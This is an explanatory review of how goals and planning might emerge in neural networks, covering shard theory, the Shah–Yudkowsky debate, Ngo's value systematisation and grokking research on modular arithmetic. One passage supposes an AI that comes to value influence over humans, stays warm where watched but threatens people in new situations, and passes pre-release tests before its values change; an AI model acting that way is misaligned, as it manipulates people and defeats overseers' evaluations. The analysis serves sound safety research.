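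In the summary's example, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward centre becomes active. Credit assignment then identifies the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, and strengthens and generalises them. After many such events, a learned influence pushes the person's decisions towards friendship in suitable situations.

The same process could operate in a neural network. The LessWrong wiki entry *shard theory* describes a shard as implemented by circuits. Reinforcement strengthens these circuits, which makes the shard more likely to become active on similar inputs. In a large network, a shard could be quite intelligent, and shards might in effect negotiate with each other. "Context-bound" therefore describes only when an aim is active, and a shard could still plan and pursue its aim cleverly.

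Pope gave more detail in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He thinks people's values affect both which plans come to mind and how people rank those plans. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. MacDermott expects the banned letter and the imposed research style to bias which plans come to mind.

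Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that much of what comes to mind is what a person has done before or finds easy, which hardly seems related to values. Pope replied that people differ in how far they endorse their own tendencies, and that other people's reactions affect this. Most people want to remain good, but few would mind a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python. So shard theory has no sharp line between habits and values, and the habits a person endorses are the most likely to last.

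Pope thinks these ideas apply to AI because brains and current AI systems learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting their inputs and to a lesser extent from reward. The predicted behaviour of an AI system also depends on how wide a range of situations activates a given shard. A shard that formed around one friend's smile might respond only to that friend, to anyone who smiles, or to the wellbeing of people in general, and the training history in the example is consistent with all three.

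### Heuristics that deepen by degrees

Shah's view also begins with heuristics, but he expects them to deepen gradually into planning, while he understands Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. In their exchange, Shah strongly agrees that plans with a large effect on the world need consequentialist reasoning, and that people will build systems capable of it.

The traveller's rule for closed roads fails at a closed bridge, but it can deepen in this way. A deeper rule is "at a closed crossing, try the nearest other crossing", and a still deeper one is "if the way is blocked, look for any connected route". The last rule fairly describes route planning, although no single step turned the habit into a plan.

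Gradual change inside a system might look sudden from outside. Suppose a project has 20 obstacles, any one of which would end it, and the system has the same independent chance of getting past each. It completes about 1% of projects if that chance is 80%, 12% if it is 90%, and 82% if it is 99%. An observer who counted only finished projects might think the system had suddenly learned to plan, but could see the steady improvement by recording how it did at every obstacle.

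The speed of the change affects how useful systems partway through it could be to people. Shah thinks some safety measures would raise the level of intelligence at which the problem became fatal, without solving it. One such measure is to build systems that state plans and leave people to carry them out. Such a plan could cause a catastrophe only if it were too complicated for those people to foresee its result. If heuristics deepen gradually, there may be a period when systems produce useful plans that people can still understand.

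Yudkowsky does not find this very reassuring. In his summary, Shah discussed whether a system made of shallow heuristics could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky objected that any AI that could do so would be dangerous because such work is powerful, whatever method the AI used. Shah thought this question was a major crux and wished the earlier debate had spent more time on it.

### How many values might become a few

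Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) is about which outcomes a system comes to value, whereas Shah's account is about how well it reaches them. Ngo describes an agent learning to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His shortest summary of the idea is "grokking values". Grokking, the closest parallel he finds in neural networks, is a rise in held-out accuracy long after training accuracy has become near perfect. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions that generalise.

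In Ngo's account, a preference for simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values and goals. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. That value accounts for many of their intuitions and settles cases the intuitions left open, but it overrides other intuitions. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may conclude that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to overlook this possibility, that a few shards could combine in a way that leaves others with almost no power.

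One of Ngo's examples is an AI system that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy. He expects a system with a mixture of separate values to behave acceptably at first, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with too many of them. But this system might come to treat both values as cases of a simpler one, gaining influence over humans. It might remain as warm and reliable as before in familiar conversations, because warmth and reliability bring influence. In a new situation where threats would bring more influence, the new value would give it a reason to threaten people that the old values didn't.

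The same process could turn obedience and ordinary morality into the aim of doing what people would have wanted in idealised conditions. Ngo therefore doesn't consider systematisation bad in itself, but he thinks it would be hard to predict or detect. It might not happen until the system receives unfamiliar inputs, just as a politician might not think seriously about how to use power until after winning an election. Tests before release could then correctly find good values that change later.

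A commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent would systematise its values. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, the commenter argued, discovering a simpler value W that accounts for them gives it no reason to care about W instead. Someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute will still want that after learning what the machine is for. Ngo replied that most values are vaguer than this and conflict with each other. An agent with two clashing rules has no procedure for choosing between them until it systematises them, and he expects highly capable minds to correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

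Another commenter suggested a less drastic repair, which is to add a special case where one rule overrides the other. Chess experts' rules become more fine-grained and collect exceptions in much the same way. If AI systems resolve conflicts this way, they end up with a longer list of context-bound habits, as MacDermott would expect. But the number of possible repairs grows quickly with the number of values. Ten values make 45 pairs that might clash and thirty make 435, and one pair may need different repairs in different contexts. A system with many values therefore has more to gain from merging them.

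Ngo accepts that narrow values may not merge into broader ones. People seldom systematise their taste in food, and he expects early advanced AI systems to be more conservative about systematising than people are, because large networks have less need to save space than brains do. He also describes the opposite process, value concretisation, in which values become narrower. Suppose a system values acquiring resources, and its developers then train it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler to represent, the broader one may disappear. He agrees that all of this is very speculative.

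### Goals that come to cover more situations

A goal may also become broader without absorbing any others. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. They expect such goals to arise mostly when a system generalises beyond its fine-tuning, the further training that follows its main training. They think that a system generalises this way because it has learned robust high-level concepts, and that its goals will probably be expressed in those concepts and so apply wherever the concepts do.

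Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which suggests to them that it had learned some language-independent representation of obedience. A more advanced system might likewise extend "follow instructions" to much longer conversations or more ambitious tasks than those in its fine-tuning. Similarly, a person's desire for approval from those around them can grow into a desire for approval from people across the world.

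The French example is evidence that a learned behaviour can extend beyond the cases that trained it, but InstructGPT had already been trained on plenty of French, so only the combination of French and instruction-following was new. Its behaviour is also what one would expect from a habit triggered by a wide range of inputs. Showing that the model had a goal would require testing whether it kept working towards the same result when obstacles were put in its way.

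Ngo and his co-authors also argue that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions until a certain time", because the network would have to represent each restriction too. But in the "blah" case, MacDermott used simplicity to argue the opposite, that a network would add a separate rule for one context. How simple a rule is depends on what the network already represents, as both Gillen and Ngo point out, so simplicity can't decide between these conclusions until someone can measure it for a given network.

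In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues add an argument from Yudkowsky, who expects more intelligent agents to come closer to maximising expected utility. Such an agent might be almost certain that it had achieved its goal and still make ever larger plans to raise the probability slightly. This would make even a modest goal broad in scope, but someone who thinks that competence rests on habits has no reason to accept Yudkowsky's premise. In another endnote, they allow that a system might learn both the goal that best matches its rewards and narrow exceptions for the few cases where the match fails.

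### What each view predicts

The table simplifies each view. MacDermott claims only that his view is plausible. The first row describes a sharp change, which is Shah's reading of Yudkowsky.

| | General planning | Habits stay separate | Habits deepen into goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of change | Sharp change when planning takes over from heuristics | Gradual and uneven, one skill at a time | Gradual, as heuristics and values cover more cases |
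| Uniformity across contexts | High: a system that plans in research plans almost everywhere | Low, even in very capable systems | Low at first, then rising |
| Behaviour under distribution shift | Finds new routes to the same outcome | Recombines familiar tactics; others don't come to mind | Early systems fall back on habits; later ones pursue broader goals |
| Stability of goals | Goals hold across contexts; habits of restraint give way | Aims switch with the context, but each can last | Early values may change as they merge or widen |

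## How a network changes from a lookup table to a rule

Researchers have closely followed small networks as they went from storing the answers to sums to calculating them. The networks' scores on unseen sums rose sharply late in training, but the computation behind that rise had been forming for thousands of steps. Nobody has yet observed planning form inside a network in enough detail to show whether it develops gradually, as Shah expects, or more suddenly.

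### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from 0 when they reach the modulus. Modulo 97, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no sign that 5 comes after 4, so the task was rather like a Sudoku. The researchers trained the network on half the table and held out the other half.

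Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and became near perfect only after about a million. An engineer who stopped training once the network had fitted its examples, as many do, would have kept a lookup table and concluded that this kind of network can't learn division.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a task about rearranging five objects, with between 25% and 30% of the table used for training, each percentage point less data raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, a network trained on 25% of the table would take five to eight times as long as one trained on 30%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. On some tables, the network had still not generalised when the researchers stopped training. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it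 had only memorised its examples, even with 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues plotted the final weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found that the numbers lay around a circle. They thought the circle reflected the structure of the task but did not work out how the network used it.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the whole computation that a one-layer transformer used for addition modulo 113. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, turns each symbol into a list of numbers, combines information from different positions using a mechanism called attention, and passes the result through neurons. The network was given "a b =" and had to output the sum modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs.

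The trained network adds numbers modulo 113 much like turning a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced positions. Starting at 0, the pointer turns by a positions, then by b more, and stops at the sum. Because 113 positions make a full turn, sums of 113 or more wrap round. The network uses several such dials at once. On the dial with frequency k, each unit turns the pointer by k positions, an angle of w = 2πk/113. The computation has four steps.

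1. The network represents each input by its coordinates on the dial: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). As a number increases, its coordinates rise and fall in waves.
2. Attention and the neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

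3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute a score that is largest when c is the correct sum:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network adds up the scores from all the dials and chooses the answer with the highest total.

For example, on a dial with seven positions, 5 + 4 is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.87 + 0.09 = 0.97 after rounding. The resulting point, (−0.22, 0.97), is the position of 2. With a second dial at k = 2, the scores in step 3 are as follows.

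| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Dial with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second dial increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra dials matter much more with 113 positions, where a single dial puts the right answer less than 0.002 ahead of the best wrong answer. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

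To check that the network worked this way, the researchers removed parts of the computation and looked at the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing the five key frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. When they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of waves, accuracy didn't change and the loss rose by only 3%.

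### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished mechanism, they could look for parts of it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which track the mechanism's formation and change more smoothly than accuracy. Restricted loss is the error when only the key frequencies contribute to the output, so it falls as the dial circuit improves. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. It is low if the network has stored the answers, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the dials.

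Training had three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

At epoch 5,000, the network answers every training pair correctly but still does poorly on the rest. It contains both a lookup table and a partly formed dial circuit, and its answers to the training pairs already depend on both, though those two scores alone wouldn't distinguish it from a pure lookup table. The circuit isn't tied to particular pairs, but it is weak. On an unseen pair, the stored answers don't help, and their stray effects on the output probably outweigh the circuit's contribution.

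Steady growth of this kind can look like a jump from outside, as it did for the project with 20 obstacles. Suppose the stored answers add random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the score of each of the 113 possible answers, and the circuit adds a bonus to the right one. With no bonus, the network is right about 1% of the time. Bonuses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 raise accuracy to 8%, 31%, 66%, 91% and 99%. Most of the gain comes in the middle, although the bonus grows evenly. In the real network, the noise also shrinks during cleanup, which makes the rise steeper.

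The internal change was somewhat uneven. Restricted loss bent at about the point where the held-out score began to rise quickly, and the total size of the weights dropped sharply during cleanup. But the measurements show that the network made progress towards the rule during the plateau, rather than finding it all at once afterwards.

The two measures also could not have given advance warning of the jump, because calculating either one requires knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using, and Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, this limitation is common because researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints,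 the copies of a network saved during training. The review considers grokking the controlled setting in which this method has worked most completely.

### Why the rule arrives late

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change mainly to weight decay. Once the network has fitted its training pairs, there is little error left to correct, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. The dial circuit can produce the same answers as the lookup table with smaller weights, so training gradually shifts the network from the table to the circuit. Later work on circuit efficiency builds on this idea. In their experiments, Nanda and colleagues found that less weight decay meant a longer delay, and that networks without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok.

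But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) tied the delay to the overall size of the weights. They used this account to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks. These results made the delay look less like a peculiarity of arithmetic.

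Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced a counterexample. They trained a simple network on addition modulo 23, with no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. Their explanation concerns features, the quantities that a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. Early in training, a network may leave its features roughly as the random starting weights made them and learn only how to combine them. In this "lazy" phase its output is approximately

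f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where x is the input, w₀ stands for the starting weights, w for the current ones, and ∇f(w₀, x) for the sensitivity of the output to each weight at the start. Since those sensitivities stay fixed, the network is only finding the best mixture of features it happened to begin with. That can be enough to fit the training data but not to generalise. Later, in the "rich" phase, the features themselves change to suit the task.

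How much feature learning matters depends on the task. To learn a quadratic function of D inputs, a network with fixed features needs a number of examples that grows like D², whereas a network that learns its features can need only a number that grows like D. For 100 inputs, that means 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants. Kumar and colleagues predicted grokking in the range between these two numbers, where the lazy solution, which keeps features fixed, fails on new data but a better solution is available.

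They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a number, α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the features barely change. As they reduced α, the delay shrank continuously and then vanished. Reducing α also worked on the transformer from the modulo-113 experiments. They do not claim to predict how much data or time the transition needs, and they say the role of the more elaborate training methods in common use remains poorly understood.

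*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the two stages mathematically, as a fast fit followed by a slow drift, and treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the drift. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it is still unclear whether the size of the weights itself causes the delay before the network generalises.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why so many networks need weight decay to get out of the first stage, and found part of the answer in the arithmetic of the loss. A network usually turns its scores z into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the loss on an example whose right answer is y is

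loss = −log(e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_c))

where the sum runs over all possible answers c. Once the network gets every training example right, it can reduce this loss simply by making all its scores larger. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one leads by 5. The loss is about 0.0067. Doubling both scores cuts it to about 0.00005, yet the network gives the same answers as before. Prieto and colleagues found that after this point the updates to the weights went largely into scaling of this kind, which delayed any useful learning.

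Eventually the scaling halts learning. Computers store numbers to limited precision, and in the usual 32-bit format, adding 0.00000004 to 1 leaves exactly 1. If the right answer leads by 17, the wrong answer adds about that much to the sum, so the computer rounds it away and the loss becomes zero. Training on that example then no longer strengthens the right answer.

Two interventions support this account. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponentials in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, previously stuck networks grokked without weight decay, even as their weights grew. When they changed the training method to discard the part of each update that only rescales the current weights, networks generalised without an initial period of memorising, in one case reaching 100% on unseen pairs within 400 steps. On this view, weight decay works because it counteracts the scaling.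 They acknowledge that this explanation of weight decay doesn't yet fully account for why the rise in accuracy is so sudden.

The feature-learning and numerical accounts fit together fairly well. Kumar and colleagues describe what changes when the network finally generalises, and Prieto and colleagues describe one obstacle to that change. Both groups removed the delay without changing the sums to be learned. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Let Me Grok for You*. They trained a smaller, weaker network until it did moderately well on unseen cases, then gave its representation of the inputs to a larger network, which generalised without delay. The long plateau therefore comes from the conditions of training. A developer might shorten or remove it without knowing, so a general rule may not always follow a long period of memorising.

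### The case for a real threshold

Some researchers still think grokking is fundamentally abrupt. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the network to an object trapped in a hollow beside a deeper one. Each training step uses only a sample of the data, which causes small random disturbances that eventually push the object over the ridge into the deeper hollow. The logarithm of the waiting time should then be proportional to the sample size divided by the learning rate (the size of each step). If an escape took 1,000 steps, doubling the sample size would raise the wait to about a million steps, ignoring constants.

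The paper derives this clear prediction in a simple, exactly solvable model, but the modulo-113 experiments are hard to reconcile with it as a general account. The transformers in those experiments used all their training pairs at every step, so there was no sampling noise, and they still grokked. They also made measurable progress during the plateau, which would not be necessary if grokking depended on a chance fluctuation.

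*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies a different kind of test, borrowed from physics, to grokking. A true phase transition, such as freezing, gets sharper as the system gets larger, while a merely rapid change does not have to. The paper reports that it can reject a smooth crossover. It also notes that earlier claims of a transition differ on its nature.

There could be a sharp boundary between training settings that lead a network to the general rule and settings that don't, even if the network learns the rule gradually. Water freezes only below a certain temperature, but a pond can still take all night to ice over. If networks learn this way, gradual change within one training run is a poor guide to what will happen when developers change the settings for the next.

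Network size also matters, though its effect is less regular. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats the delay as the result of a race between memorisation and generalisation, in which the time each needs varies with network size. Networks grokked consistently over a narrower range of sizes as the modulus increased. At the three largest moduli compared, 193, 197 and 199, no size tested produced a delay in all ten of its training runs.

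### Looking for grokking in language models

Language models learn mainly through pretraining, in which they predict the next token in a huge body of text. They see most of that text only once or a few times, whereas the small networks see the same few thousand sums thousands of times. It isn't obvious that anything like grokking should happen during pretraining, or how one would recognise it.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low, and compared the timing with the model's scores on tests of mathematics, code, common sense and specialised knowledge. They reported "local" grokking rather than a single moment when the whole model grokked. Scores on one group of questions rose some time after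 the loss on related training text had levelled off, and this delay tended to be longer for text that the model memorised later.

They also examined how inputs move through OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model in which each input passes through only some of the parts, called experts. After the loss had levelled off, related inputs began to take more similar routes through the experts. Measures of these routes correlated with test scores much more strongly than training loss did, with absolute correlations above 0.9 in all four domains. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, these measures can be computed without knowing what mechanism the network ends up learning.

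The evidence for grokking itself is weaker. Li and colleagues recognise that, with a single pass through the data, the loss on a text can be low before the model has seen it, and they say that earlier work might have counted this as generalisation. Calling a text "memorised" therefore doesn't mean that the model has stored it. They also grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became stably correct. This guarantees that each group's score rises at a particular checkpoint, whatever the cause. Ten checkpoints are also too few to show whether a rise was sudden.

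Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, that the OLMoE study gave each checkpoint some extra training before testing it, so pretraining may not have produced the pattern by itself. They tried to get closer to the original division between training and held-out examples, and chose grammar because they could search the training text for particular phrases.

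The test items were pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if the crucial phrase from either sentence ("this sketch" or "this sketches") occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. The researchers trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps.

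In Muckatira and colleagues' main experiments, the 60-million-weight model reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs between 100 and 900 steps before it did on unexposed pairs, for five kinds of grammatical rule. Randomly dividing the pairs into groups of the same sizes seldom produced such a long lag. They also measured the difference in log-probability between the good and the bad sentence, which can change smoothly where accuracy jumps. For most of the rules, this difference generally increased over the same period as accuracy.

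The five rules come from a set of 67, most of which were dropped because the models learned them too early or too late, or because the phrases were unsuitable. One of the six that remained showed no lag, and the researchers excluded it from the main analysis. A model that has never seen the phrase "this sketch" will still have seen the same rule in "this dog" and "this house". The random divisions also don't fully control for how common the words are. Phrases that occur in the training text are likely to contain more common words than phrases that don't, and a model may learn to handle common words first. The study counted a phrase as exposed if it occurred at any point in the 2,000 steps, so some of the early successes may have come before the model saw the phrase.

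The lag in grammar is also small. Generalisation came a few hundred steps after memorisation in a short run, whereas in the original division experiment it took about a thousand times as long as memorisation. These searches support only the modest conclusion that different abilities begin to generalise at different times during pretraining, and that the overall loss doesn't show when. Muckatira and colleagues saw the loss on the training text fall smoothly while the grammatical rules improved at different checkpoints. If a large model acquires thousands of abilities, each fairly suddenly but at its own time, the average will still look gradual.

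### Gradual inside, sudden outside

When the network learned modular addition, its mechanism changed gradually, as Shah expects, but its behaviour changed abruptly. The dial circuit took thousands of epochs to form, but tests on unseen sums alone would have given no warning of it. So whether systems partway along the spectrum would give people time to prepare, as Shah hopes, depends on what people measure. The sharper change that Shah attributes to Yudkowsky is a fair description of the held-out score but not of the weights.

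Partway through training, the network was a mixture of two mechanisms, a narrow lookup table and a general rule, so neither view quite fits it. The rule formed beside the table, and training then removed the table. This differs from the traveller, whose habit about closed roads deepens into route planning. If planning forms the way the rule did, a system could behave entirely like a collection of habits while already containing a weak planner, and its behaviour could change a good deal once training removed whatever was masking the planner. This is a conjecture from one small network that performs a single task with a single main circuit. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so it can't show what a half-formed rule does under distribution shift.

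To settle whether the change is gradual or abrupt in large models, researchers would need to test one ability at a time at many closely spaced checkpoints, using scores that give partial credit. They would also need to identify the mechanism behind that ability and trace it back through training. For the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky, the ability would have to be something like finding a new route to an outcome when an obstacle appears. The gradual view would gain support if parts of the mechanism grew steadily before the behaviour appeared, and the abrupt view would gain support if they were absent until just before it. Repeating this on models of different sizes would show whether the change becomes more abrupt with scale.

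*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a stricter requirement: a theory of such changes should predict both when the visible jump will happen and the curve of hidden progress before it. For modular addition, researchers have drawn the hidden curve only after the jump. A forecast made during the plateau, for a network whose final mechanism nobody yet knew, would be much stronger evidence that they understand the change. Warning people of such a change would also require a forecast like this.

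## How the amount and variety of training data set the outcome

The first grokking experiments showed that whether a network memorises sums or learns a rule for addition depends heavily on how many examples it trains on. Other researchers have since turned such observations into rough laws. These laws could be useful to an observer because developers know what data went into a system long before anyone understands its weights.

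### Why more examples favour a rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, compare circuits by how much weight they need. (The second author is the Rohin Shah who debated Yudkowsky.) An efficient circuit gives the right answer a high score using small weights. This matters because training with weight decay reduces the following total:

total loss = error on the training data + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

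λ is the strength of the weight decay. A lookup table needs another entry for each new example, so its weights must grow with the data. The circuit that adds by rotation gives the right answer to new sums without any additions, so its weights can stay the same size whether there are 500 examples or 5,000.

Suppose the rotation circuit needs squared weights of 500 in total, and a lookup table needs 0.5 per stored example. With 400 examples, the table needs 200, less than the rotation circuit. With 4,000, it needs 2,000, four times as much as the rotation circuit. The two are equal at 1,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Above that size, training can lower the total loss by shifting weight from the table to the rotation circuit. Making the weight decay coefficient λ ten times larger multiplies both penalties by ten, so the crossover stays at 1,000. Stronger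 weight decay should therefore make the network settle on one circuit sooner, without changing which one it settles on.

To check the basic claim, the researchers measured each kind of circuit separately. They obtained pure lookup tables by training networks on random labels, and nearly pure rules by training on large datasets and confirming that over 95% of the output came from the rotation mechanism. The tables needed larger weights to produce a given score for the right answer as the number of examples grew, but the rules did not. The size of the weights needed also depended heavily on the random starting weights, and the most efficient tables needed smaller weights than the rules.

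The theory implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, then continued training them on between 390 and 1,494 of the same sums. The networks still got every remaining training sum right, so training accuracy showed no change. But on the smallest subsets, their accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The drop happened over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the strength of the weight decay hardly affected that range. The researchers call this ungrokking. Networks often forget old skills while learning new ones, but these networks lost the rule when examples were removed and nothing new was taught.

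Close to the critical size, the table and the rule are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with both. The researchers trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six clearly ended with partial generalisation. One of them levelled off at 83% accuracy on unseen sums. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. The theory allowed for such mixtures but did not require them, so the small number is consistent with it.

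These experiments also showed that the critical size varies even for one task. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% on unseen sums with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned the rule were still at about 70% after further training on only 800 to 1,000. Keeping a rule apparently takes less data than learning one, so an observer would need to know what a system trained on earlier as well as what it trained on last.

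Varma and colleagues name two main limits to their explanation. First, it relies on weight decay, but some networks grok without weight decay. They suspect that ordinary training also favours efficient circuits, though more weakly. Second, it assumes nothing lies between the memorised table and the general rule. In language, a network can use many circuits of differing efficiency, so they do not expect such a clear competition between two circuits. This bears on the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky about sudden change, because if a task allows a series of heuristics, each a little more general than the last, adding data could move a network through them gradually.

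### A fitted law for the delay

Knowing which circuit should win does not tell us how long the change will take. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured this for 384 combinations of settings. The networks were simple ones with two hidden layers, and they learned either addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria varied the width of the network, the share of the table used for training (from 30% to 97%), the learning rate and the weight decay. Of the 384 runs, 28 became unstable. Of the other 356, 297 reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples within 150,000 steps. The law fitted to those 297 is

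steps to generalise ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × (weight decay)^(−0.64)

Doubling the data divides the number of steps by about 4.1 (2^2.04), while doubling the width divides it by only about 1.2 (2^0.27). Halving the time would take about 40% more data or, if the law held that far, a network 13 times as wide. Kataria tested only three widths, the largest four times the smallest. The data can't grow beyond the full table, and going from 30% to 97% of the table should make generalisation about 11 times faster.

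The fit accounts for about 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time (R² = 0.732), and adding interactions between the settings raises R² to 0.821. When Kataria left out one level of a setting and predicted the time for it from the other levels, the typical error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one prediction in ten was wrong by a factor of at least 2.5. Because the time ranges from a few hundred steps to over 100,000, these predictions are useful, though not precise. The fit applies only to small networks doing modular arithmetic, and Kataria did not test transformers.

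The law probably fails close to the critical dataset size. According to the formula, cutting the data from 30% of the table to 25% should make training take 1.45 times as long, but the transformers that Power and colleagues trained took five to eight times as long. Their task was different, so the comparison is rough, but Varma and colleagues also describe a delay that grows more steeply as the data shrink.

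Kataria's results on weight decay look harder to reconcile with those of Varma and colleagues, who found that the strength of weight decay did not affect which solution a network ends up with. In Kataria's experiments, nearly all the networks generalised at a weight decay of 1.0 or more, and fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below about 1.0 the lookup table is stable, however long training lasts. But the runs stopped at 150,000 steps, and by the fitted law a network with a weight decay of 0.1 needs over four times as long as one with 1.0, so some of the networks that failed may just have needed more training. Even Kataria's smallest training sets, with thousands of examples, were well above the sizes at which Varma and colleagues saw partial generalisation, although a different kind of network may have a different critical size.

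### When more data slows learning

Once there is enough data to learn a rule, adding more does not always speed up learning. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports one such case, in which small transformers learned a task from biology: scoring how well two strings of DNA letters match. Given two strings of five letters, the network must fill in a 6 × 6 grid of numbers. Each inner cell is the largest of three candidates: the cell diagonally above plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't, the cell above minus 5, and the cell to the left minus 5. An answer counts as correct only if the whole grid is right.

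The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 examples. The networks needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on unseen strings with an intermediate dataset size, and needed more with the largest. On three-digit multiplication, by contrast, adding data sped up learning up to a point and then made little difference.

Part of the apparent conflict with Kataria's law arises because the studies count training time differently. The networks of So and colleagues processed 160 examples per update, so one pass through 1,000 examples took about six updates and one pass through 100,000 took 625. Larger datasets still needed fewer passes. Kataria's networks processed the whole training set at every step, so each step was one pass. The studies do differ, however, in the total number of examples processed. Doubling the data in Kataria's experiments cuts the number of steps by a factor of 4.1 but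 doubles the work in each, so the total falls by about half. In the DNA task, the total rises once the dataset is past its best size.

To see what the extra data was doing, So and colleagues attached four random bits to each grid. No rule predicts those bits, so the network has to memorise them. On large datasets, the networks learned to produce the entire grid before they had memorised the four bits, and memorising took longer as the dataset grew. Around the point where generalisation began, adding examples helped networks fit the whole training set in fewer updates. A partly learned rule already covers many examples, which leaves less to memorise.

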